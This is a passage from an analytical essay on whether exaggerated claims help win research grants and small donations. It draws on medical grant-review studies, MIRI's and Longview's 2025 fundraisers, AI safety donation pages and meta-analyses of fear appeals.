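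It is less clear whether exaggeration in applications spreads to what researchers say elsewhere. Wang and Sun (2026), in *Strategic decoupling between grant and publication language in AI and cancer research*, compared 400 funded grants from the United States and China with the most cited paper from each grant. They used a language model to score the texts for grand claims about national needs and social transformation, and checked a fifth of the pairs against human ratings. Applications for AI research made more of these claims than applications for cancer research, but most of the grand language was missing from the published papers.

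*Promotional Language (Hype) in Abstracts of Publications of National Institutes of Health–Funded Research* (Millar, Batalo and Budgell, 2023) reports that 133 of the 139 words it examined had also become more common in journal abstracts, with trends similar to those in applications. Papers can still contain less hype than applications, even if both contain more than they used to. If AI safety researchers behave like the scientists Wang and Sun studied, the claims they tailor to funders will mostly be in applications that critics never see, so their public interviews will be a poor place to look for such claims.

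### Reviewers' caution

Other studies suggest that reviewers dislike some kinds of ambition. *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment in a real grant competition at an American medical school. Each of the 142 researchers recruited scored 15 randomly chosen proposals out of 150, without knowing who had written them.

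The most novel proposals got lower scores. A proposal counted as novel if it combined medical subject keywords that had never appeared together in the published literature. In an earlier version of the paper, *The Novelty Paradox & Bias for Normal Science* (2012), a proposal one standard deviation more novel ranked about seven places lower out of 150. Most of the penalty fell on the most novel fifth of proposals, while a little more novelty helped fairly conventional ones. The researchers couldn't assign novelty at random, so the most novel proposals may have scored lower because they were less promising.

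Boudreau and colleagues assigned the reviewers at random, so their other result is more reliable. Reviewers whose own work was closest to the topic scored proposals about one point lower on a ten-point scale than those whose work was furthest from it. The researchers think this is because experts notice more flaws.

*Conservatism Gets Funded?* (Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues, 2021) examined how reviewers influence one another. In two medical competitions, 369 reviewers scored 97 proposals on scales that went up to 8 or 9. They then saw a range of scores that the researchers had made up and attributed to other reviewers, with no written criticism, and could change their own scores.

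| Reviews included | Average cut after seeing lower scores | Average rise after seeing higher scores |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| Only those with a middling first score | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| Middling first scores, comparing each reviewer's own reviews | 0.91 | 0.51 |

(The changes are relative to reviewers who saw scores similar to their own.)

In the full sample, reviewers changed their scores much more after seeing scores lower than their own than after seeing higher ones. But a reviewer who had already given a very high score couldn't be shown a higher one, so reviews with middling initial scores give a fairer comparison. Among those, the difference almost disappears in the simplest estimate, but it returns when the researchers compare each reviewer's own reviews with one another. The bias towards negative opinions is probably real but may be smaller than the headline figures suggest.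 Reviewers who saw lower scores also tended to go back and look for weaknesses in the proposal.

Funding agencies can make this caution worse by averaging reviewers' scores, because a proposal with scores of 10, 10 and 0 then ranks below one with three 7s. Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023) point out in *Choose Your Moments* that novel ideas are less likely to get consistently high ratings.

None of these experiments tested how reviewers respond to frightening claims. A plan to make superintelligence safe by an untried method would be novel in roughly Boudreau and colleagues' sense, but a high risk estimate would not, because AI safety grantmakers have been hearing such estimates for years. If grantmakers share the medical reviewers' tastes, they will judge pessimists with strange plans more harshly than pessimists with ordinary ones.

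### Applications written with language models

Language models have made it easy for anyone to write a fluent application. In *LLM Signals in Funded Grants*, Naser (2026) counted how often words that these models overuse appeared in 221,425 funded abstracts from the NIH, the NSF and the main British funder. After the release of ChatGPT, these words became 27% more common at the NIH and more than 50% more common at the other two. Their use has since declined at the NSF and in Britain, perhaps because newer models overuse different words. Like Millar and colleagues' first study, this one includes only successful applications.

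*The Rise of Large Language Models* (Qian, Wen and colleagues, 2026) covers rejected applications as well as funded ones. The researchers obtained confidential submissions from two American universities, about 5,700 in all according to Times Higher Education's *Large language models reduce originality of research proposals* (2026). They estimated how much of each abstract a language model had written or changed, then compared applications by the same person. High use was associated with a chance of NIH funding about four percentage points higher than low use, but with no detectable difference at the NSF.

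Using a language model isn't the same as exaggerating, and applications with more machine-written text were also more like work the agency had recently funded. That similarity doesn't seem to come only from style. When Qian and colleagues had a model rewrite abstracts from 2021, the abstracts scored almost the same on originality, so the researchers who relied on these tools were probably proposing more conventional projects. The study can't show whether the conventional ideas, the smoother prose or something else helped at the NIH, but it doesn't support the idea that applicants win by making the boldest claim.

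### The promise of a solution and the size of a problem

Nearly all of this evidence is about how applicants praise their own projects. Only ten of Millar and colleagues' 139 words are in the group that describes the problem, such as "alarming", "devastating" and "dire". Some of those ten, such as "elusive" and "unanswered", usually describe a gap in knowledge rather than a danger. A few words in other groups, such as "urgent", could refer to either the problem or the project.

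Peng et al. and Qiu et al. counted all 139 words together, so their results can't show whether calling a disease "devastating" helps as much as calling a treatment "revolutionary". Anyone with access to their data could check this fairly easily by repeating the analysis with only the ten words that describe problems, though ten might be too few to detect a small effect.

The two kinds of exaggeration probably don't help applicants equally. Exaggerating a problem also helps any rivals who work on it, so it helps an applicant most when the rivals work on something else. For example, a team that studies AI-designed viruses might gain by exaggerating that danger if it is competing with a team that studies AI takeover.

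Exaggeration is also much harder to detect in an estimate of the risk from AI than in the death toll from a disease, because a reviewer can look up how many people died of malaria last year but can't check the probability that AI will cause human extinction. The medical evidence may therefore understate how much applicants exaggerate a problem that nobody can measure. But grantmakers also have less reason to believe a number they can't check.

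### From medical panels to AI safety funders

An AI safety grantmaker often knows the applicant, may have contacted them first, and can question them for an hour. A medical reviewer reading a stranger's proposal has less information. An extra promotional word such as "groundbreaking" should therefore have even less effect in AI safety than the small effect Peng and colleagues found. Exaggeration in conversation could still work, but none of these studies measured it.

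Many AI safety grantmakers are also close to the work they fund. If they resemble the experts in Boudreau and colleagues' study, they will see the flaws in an oversold plan. They are also likely to deal with the applicant again. A lab that promises a working method within two years and doesn't produce one will have to explain why when it seeks renewal, and it has few other large funders to turn to. This discourages applicants from exaggerating what their project will achieve, but not what AI will do in 2050.

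Some funders and their staff have published risk estimates, so an applicant who wants to please them can give a similar number instead of the highest one. Qian and colleagues found that applications are drifting towards recently funded work, which makes such imitation plausible. It would favor moderate estimates at a funder whose staff hold moderate estimates themselves, though Open Philanthropy's contest judges disagreed too widely in 2023 to give applicants a clear estimate to copy.

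Lane and colleagues' results apply more to some funders than to others, depending on how each makes decisions. The Long-Term Future Fund averaged its managers' ratings, so a few low scores could lead to a rejection, much as they would on a medical panel. At Coefficient Giving, a typical grant now needs only an investigator and one other person, so there are fewer colleagues to lower a score, but also fewer to support an applicant whom one of them dislikes. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's recommenders revise their opinions after hearing from one another, but one who remains enthusiastic can still direct money to a group that the others no longer support.

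The medical studies are most relevant to open calls, where AI safety funders also have to judge strangers from what they write. Those calls may become harder to run. *Research funders 'flooded with AI-assisted applications'* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reports an analysis showing that applications to 12 research funders worldwide rose by an average of 57% between 2022 and 2025, and links the increase to generative AI. If the same happens in AI safety, where grantmakers are already short of time, they may skim more applications and give more weight to confident prose, or they may stop trusting the prose and rely even more on people they already know.

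## Alarm in appeals to small donors

A small donor can't question an AI safety group's staff as a grantmaker can, and usually has only a web page and perhaps an interview to go on. Alarm therefore ought to raise money more easily from the public than from professionals. The most detailed figures come from MIRI, which in December 2025 ran its first fundraiser in six years.

### MIRI's fundraiser

In its appeal, MIRI (2025) quoted a passage from Yudkowsky and Soares's book, in which they write that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current techniques, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". They add that this isn't hyperbole, and that people can still prevent it. The rest of the appeal is mostly about MIRI's work and budget. MIRI wanted to hire more people to warn the public and to help policymakers design an international halt. It asked for $6 million by midnight on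 31 December, with SFF matching the first $1.6 million.

About 350 people gave $1,802,437, and SFF paid its full match. MIRI also reports how the donors divided, which makes it possible to work out average gifts:

| Donors | Number | Share of the money | Average gift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returning | 155 | 62% | about $7,200 |
| New | 195 | 38% | about $3,500 |
| All | about 350 | 100% | about $5,150 |

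Most of these people gave less than the average, because only about 50 gave $5,000 or more. MIRI also counts all its anonymous donors as one person, so the true number of donors is higher and the true average lower.

The new donors are a better test of how much money alarm can raise, since the returning ones had supported MIRI before. MIRI says interviews with Yudkowsky and Soares about the book had received millions of views. The 195 new donors gave roughly $685,000, less than SFF alone recommended for GovAI that year. Some of them may have followed MIRI for a decade without giving, so even that sum may not all be due to the book.

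The timing of the gifts suggests that ordinary fundraising pressures mattered a lot. MIRI received $514,853 before 25 December and $1,287,584 from then on, including $582,427 on the last day. The match and the tax year were both about to end, while the argument about extinction had not become any stronger during the month.

MIRI calls this the strongest fundraiser in its history. But MIRI didn't run a milder appeal, so nobody can tell from this result how much one would have raised.

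### A calmer appeal

Until 2026, Longview Philanthropy ran the Emerging Challenges Fund, which let anyone contribute to grants on AI, engineered pathogens and nuclear weapons. Longview told donors that expert grantmakers would follow the field and spend the money well, so donors didn't have to investigate each organisation. According to Longview's *Join 2000+ people donating through the ECF* (2025), 2,171 donors contributed $1.5 million in 2025, or about $690 each.

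Longview's calm appeal attracted six times as many donors as MIRI's alarming one, but the average gift to MIRI was seven times as large, so the totals were similar. This is weak evidence about the effect of alarm because the fundraisers differed in other ways. Longview posted its figures on 19 November, before the season in which MIRI raised nearly all of its money. MIRI had matching funds and a deadline, and some of its supporters had become rich in technology or cryptocurrency. Longview's fund took recurring donations, which suit people who give modest amounts, and some of its donors may have cared mainly about nuclear war.

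Longview's figure of 2,171 donors for 2025 may be a running total. Longview Philanthropy's *Emerging Challenges Fund* (2026), which announced the fund's closure, reports "more than 2,000" donors since August 2022. Either almost everyone who ever gave did so in 2025, or the 2,171 includes donors from earlier years. If it does, fewer people gave the $1.5 million, and the average gift in 2025 was larger than $690.

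Longview closed the fund because running it well took sustained attention, and the staff thought they were better placed to advise major donors. The fund granted a little over $3.5 million in four years. Longview directed over $50 million in 2025 alone (Longview Philanthropy, 2025), so the public fund brought in about 3% of the amount directed through its other work.

### What the appeals claim

An appeal can stress how large the danger is, how soon it will arrive, or what a gift will achieve. Campaign groups and research groups mix these differently, as shown by the pages of PauseAI US, PauseAI (its international counterpart), ControlAI, the Center for AI Safety (*Help us mitigate AI risks*), and the Future of Life Institute (*Donate*).

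| Group | Size of the risk | Urgency | What support achieves |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | Everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence with current methods | The next few years may be an especially important window | More staff for public warnings and for work on a halt |
| PauseAI US | Human extinction, with no probability | "before it's too late" | Local groups, lobbying, calls to lawmakers |
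| PauseAI | Hardly mentioned | None | Small grants, stipends, protests, software |
| ControlAI | Extinction risk "on par with nuclear war" | Superintelligence could arrive "before 2030" | Messages to lawmakers (the page asks for action, not money) |
| Center for AI Safety | Experts compare it to "pandemics or nuclear war" | Research is "highly neglected" | Research, training, advice to governments |
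| Future of Life Institute | "extreme, large-scale risks" | None | More staff, new projects, independence from any one donor |

None of these pages gives a probability of catastrophe, so a reader cannot tell whether an organization's leader would say 30% or 90%, a difference that might matter to a grantmaker. MIRI's page comes closest to stating a probability, since its wording implies near-certainty.

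The Center for AI Safety and the Future of Life Institute use less alarming language on their donation pages than their leaders use elsewhere. ControlAI's page quotes Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, saying that "We seriously risk human extinction by building superintelligence". It also quotes Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, calling no threat more urgent than uncontrolled AI. On the donation pages, the center moves quickly from extinction to its research programme, and the institute promises "a positive future for life on Earth". If these groups had found that alarm raises more money, they would probably use it there. The institute may not care, though, because small gifts hardly matter to an organisation that received $665 million from Buterin.

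Research groups can sound urgent too. On its donation page, *Invest in a future where AI benefits everyone*, FAR.AI tells donors that the window for integrating AI safely "is narrowing", but it is raising money for research, community programmes and policy discussions.

Groups that want a mass following disagree on whether extinction should be the message. ControlAI counts it as a failure if its staff spend time on job losses or AI ethics, because it wants the public to understand one danger. Humans in Control (2026), a newer group that wants to make AI safeguards an issue in the 2028 presidential election, talks about jobs, data centers, child safety and scams alongside catastrophic risks. Both want an international agreement on superintelligence, but Humans in Control seems to have concluded that fear of extinction isn't enough to build a broad movement.

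### Do frightening charity appeals raise more?

Experiments on charity appeals usually compare a negative version, about what happens if nobody helps, with a positive one, about what help can do. *Attitudes and donation behavior toward positive and negative charity appeals* (Erlandsson, Nilsson and Västfjäll, 2018) reports four such comparisons. People liked the positive appeals more and thought better of the organisation behind them, but how much they liked an appeal poorly predicted whether they gave. The negative appeals raised more money in two of the studies and at least as much in the other two.

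In an earlier pair of experiments, *Positive appeals are liked, but negative appeals work better*, Erlandsson and Nilsson (2015) report that the negative advertisement raised more money because it made people more likely to give everything they had available in the experiment, not because it persuaded more people to give. MIRI's few donors and large gifts look a bit like this pattern, although its donors' wealth is a simpler explanation.

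In Chou and Murnighan (2013), in *Life or Death Decisions*, the researchers tried the idea outside a laboratory. They emailed 3,534 students about a blood drive, with different wording for different dormitories, fraternities and sororities:

| Email | Students who came to donate |
|---|---|
| "Prevent a death" | 1.31% |
| "Save a life" | 0.78% |
| Time and place only | 0.80% |

Describing the need as urgent made no significant difference (1.09% against 1.00%), which counts against the view that phrases like "before it's too late" bring in the money.

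The main result is less reliable than it looks. Everyone in a residence received the same email, so a few keen friends in one dormitory could have changed the result. The percentages also imply only about 35 donors, including roughly 18 after the "death" emails and 11 after the "life" emails, whereas 119 people came to the blood drive, perhaps mostly from elsewhere. If the comparison rests on 18 people against 11, chance could easily have produced the difference.

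Chou and Murnighan also asked 182 students to guess how much a philanthropist would give after reading a charity's flyer. The average guess was about $12,400 when the flyer referred to preventing a decline in the charity's work and $7,000 when it referred to achieving an increase. No philanthropists took part, so the result shows only how students expect philanthropists to respond.

Negative appeals did not work better in every study. In *Charitable crowdfunding donation-intention estimation depending on emotional project images*, donors made similar decisions whether they had seen happy or unhappy pictures of the people they could help. In interviews afterwards, some said the happy pictures had made them feel sorry for the people too. The researchers also cite evidence that people who constantly see distressing images may turn against the advertisements and help less.

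*Behaviour Change Techniques* cites Erlandsson and colleagues' suggestion that negative wording raises more when people don't expect a lasting relationship with the charity. A group that frightens people into giving once may have trouble getting a second gift, which would be a problem for MIRI because returning donors supplied most of its money.

### Fear needs something to do

A much larger literature covers "fear appeals", messages that warn people of a danger and recommend a way to avoid it. Most of these studies concern health. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined 248 samples totalling 27,372 people. On average, fear moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour 0.29 standard deviations in the direction the message recommended. The average person who saw the frightening message was therefore further in that direction than about 61% of the comparison group.

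The effect was larger when the message also told people that the recommended action would work or that they could do it, and when they had to act only once. A single donation fits the last condition better than years of volunteering.

Past a certain point, making a message more frightening may also add little to its persuasiveness. Tannenbaum and colleagues found only partial support for the idea that very frightening messages persuade more than moderately frightening ones, but no sign that the strongest messages backfire. A group that has already told the public that AI could kill everyone may therefore gain little by raising its probability estimate.

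Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, separated the two kinds of reassurance, using 158 comparisons with 19,736 people. Fear worked better when the message said that the action was effective. Telling people that they were capable of doing it made no detectable difference. (More than half of the earlier analysis's sample is in this one too, so the two aren't independent.)

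Researchers disagree about what fear does without that reassurance. Tannenbaum and colleagues found that it still works, but less well. *Threatening communication* (Peters, Ruiter and Kok, 2013) included only experiments that varied both the threat and the reassurance and measured behaviour. In those experiments, the threat changed behaviour only when people had good reason to think that acting would help, and then by 0.31 standard deviations. Only six studies met this stricter standard, so the question remains open.

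*Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found that fear generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one of the studies checked whether people got vaccinated, and in that study the frightening message made no difference.

Someone who gives MIRI $100 out of fear of superintelligence is in almost exactly as much danger as before, whereas someone who fears tetanus can get a vaccine and be protected. AI safety appeals therefore have a disadvantage that the appeals in the health studies mostly don't, and it grows as the stated risk rises, because a reader who accepts that doom is nearly certain may decide that no gift will help. This probably explains why MIRI follows "The default outcome is lethal" with "the situation is not hopeless".

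In *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, ControlAI's Miotti, Amadori and Alfour give the group about a 10% chance of securing an international ban on superintelligence with $50 million a year, and about 30% with $500 million a year. They admit that these figures are mostly gut feeling. If every dollar of one year's $50 million contributed equally, $100 would buy a 1 in 5 million chance of a ban, and less if the campaign took several years. That could still be an excellent use of $100 for somebody who thinks a ban would save eight billion lives, but such a small chance is hard to use in an appeal to small donors.

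So a group would probably raise more money from the public by exaggerating what a gift achieves than by exaggerating the danger. The same seemed true of grant applications. The public is less able than a grantmaker to check either claim, though, so the temptation to exaggerate may be greater.

These questions would be far easier to test on small donors than on grantmakers. A group such as ControlAI, which has 180,000 email subscribers, could send two versions of an appeal to random halves of its mailing list. If 2% of people normally responded, the group would need about 3,800 recipients per version to have a good chance of detecting a rise to 3%.

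### How much the public can pay for

ControlAI asks those subscribers to write to their lawmakers rather than to give money, and about 2% write when it emails them. If the same 2% each gave $690, the average for Longview's fund, one appeal would raise about $2.5 million, a twentieth of the $50 million a year that ControlAI wants. But giving $690 is a good deal harder than sending an email. Miotti and colleagues invite individual gifts of $100,000 or more and say they are "not set up to receive smaller donations". So one of the most alarming campaigns in the field has decided that small donors aren't worth the administrative work, at least for now.

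The public gives much less than institutions do. MIRI's fundraiser and Longview's fund together collected $3.3 million from individuals in 2025, less than 1% of what Coefficient Giving committed that year to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding. The $1.8 million MIRI raised covered less than three months of its expected 2026 spending, and Moskovitz's gift a few weeks later was more than five times as large.

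An organisation that hopes for both small donations and large gifts has to consider how much money blunt language might cost it. If more frightening wording raised MIRI's public donations by half, or $900,000, but cut its chance of a $10 million gift by ten percentage points, the expected loss of $1 million would exceed the gain by $100,000. Moskovitz gave right after MIRI's bluntest year, so the wording may not have reduced his giving. Public donations are almost irrelevant to Resolution, since 350 donors like MIRI's would add about 1% to its $160 million grant.

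Public alarm could also bring in large donations, because rich people read public appeals. The anonymous donor who made up MIRI's shortfall evidently knew about its appeal. A visible crowd of supporters may also reassure a large donor that a campaign is making progress. If so, the 350 donors were worth more to MIRI than the $1.8 million they gave, and the incentive to alarm the public is stronger than their donations alone would make it.

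The incentive to raise alarm is strongest for groups that can't expect institutional money whatever they say. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, wrote in the EA Forum post *Please vote for PauseAI US in the Donation Election* that Open Philanthropy wouldn't fund the group "for political reasons" and that "it's all down to people like you". Such a group has no grantmaker to offend, and modest sums matter to it. One PauseAI US fundraising campaign sought $10,000 for software to help supporters phone their representatives, and nine people had given $6,375.
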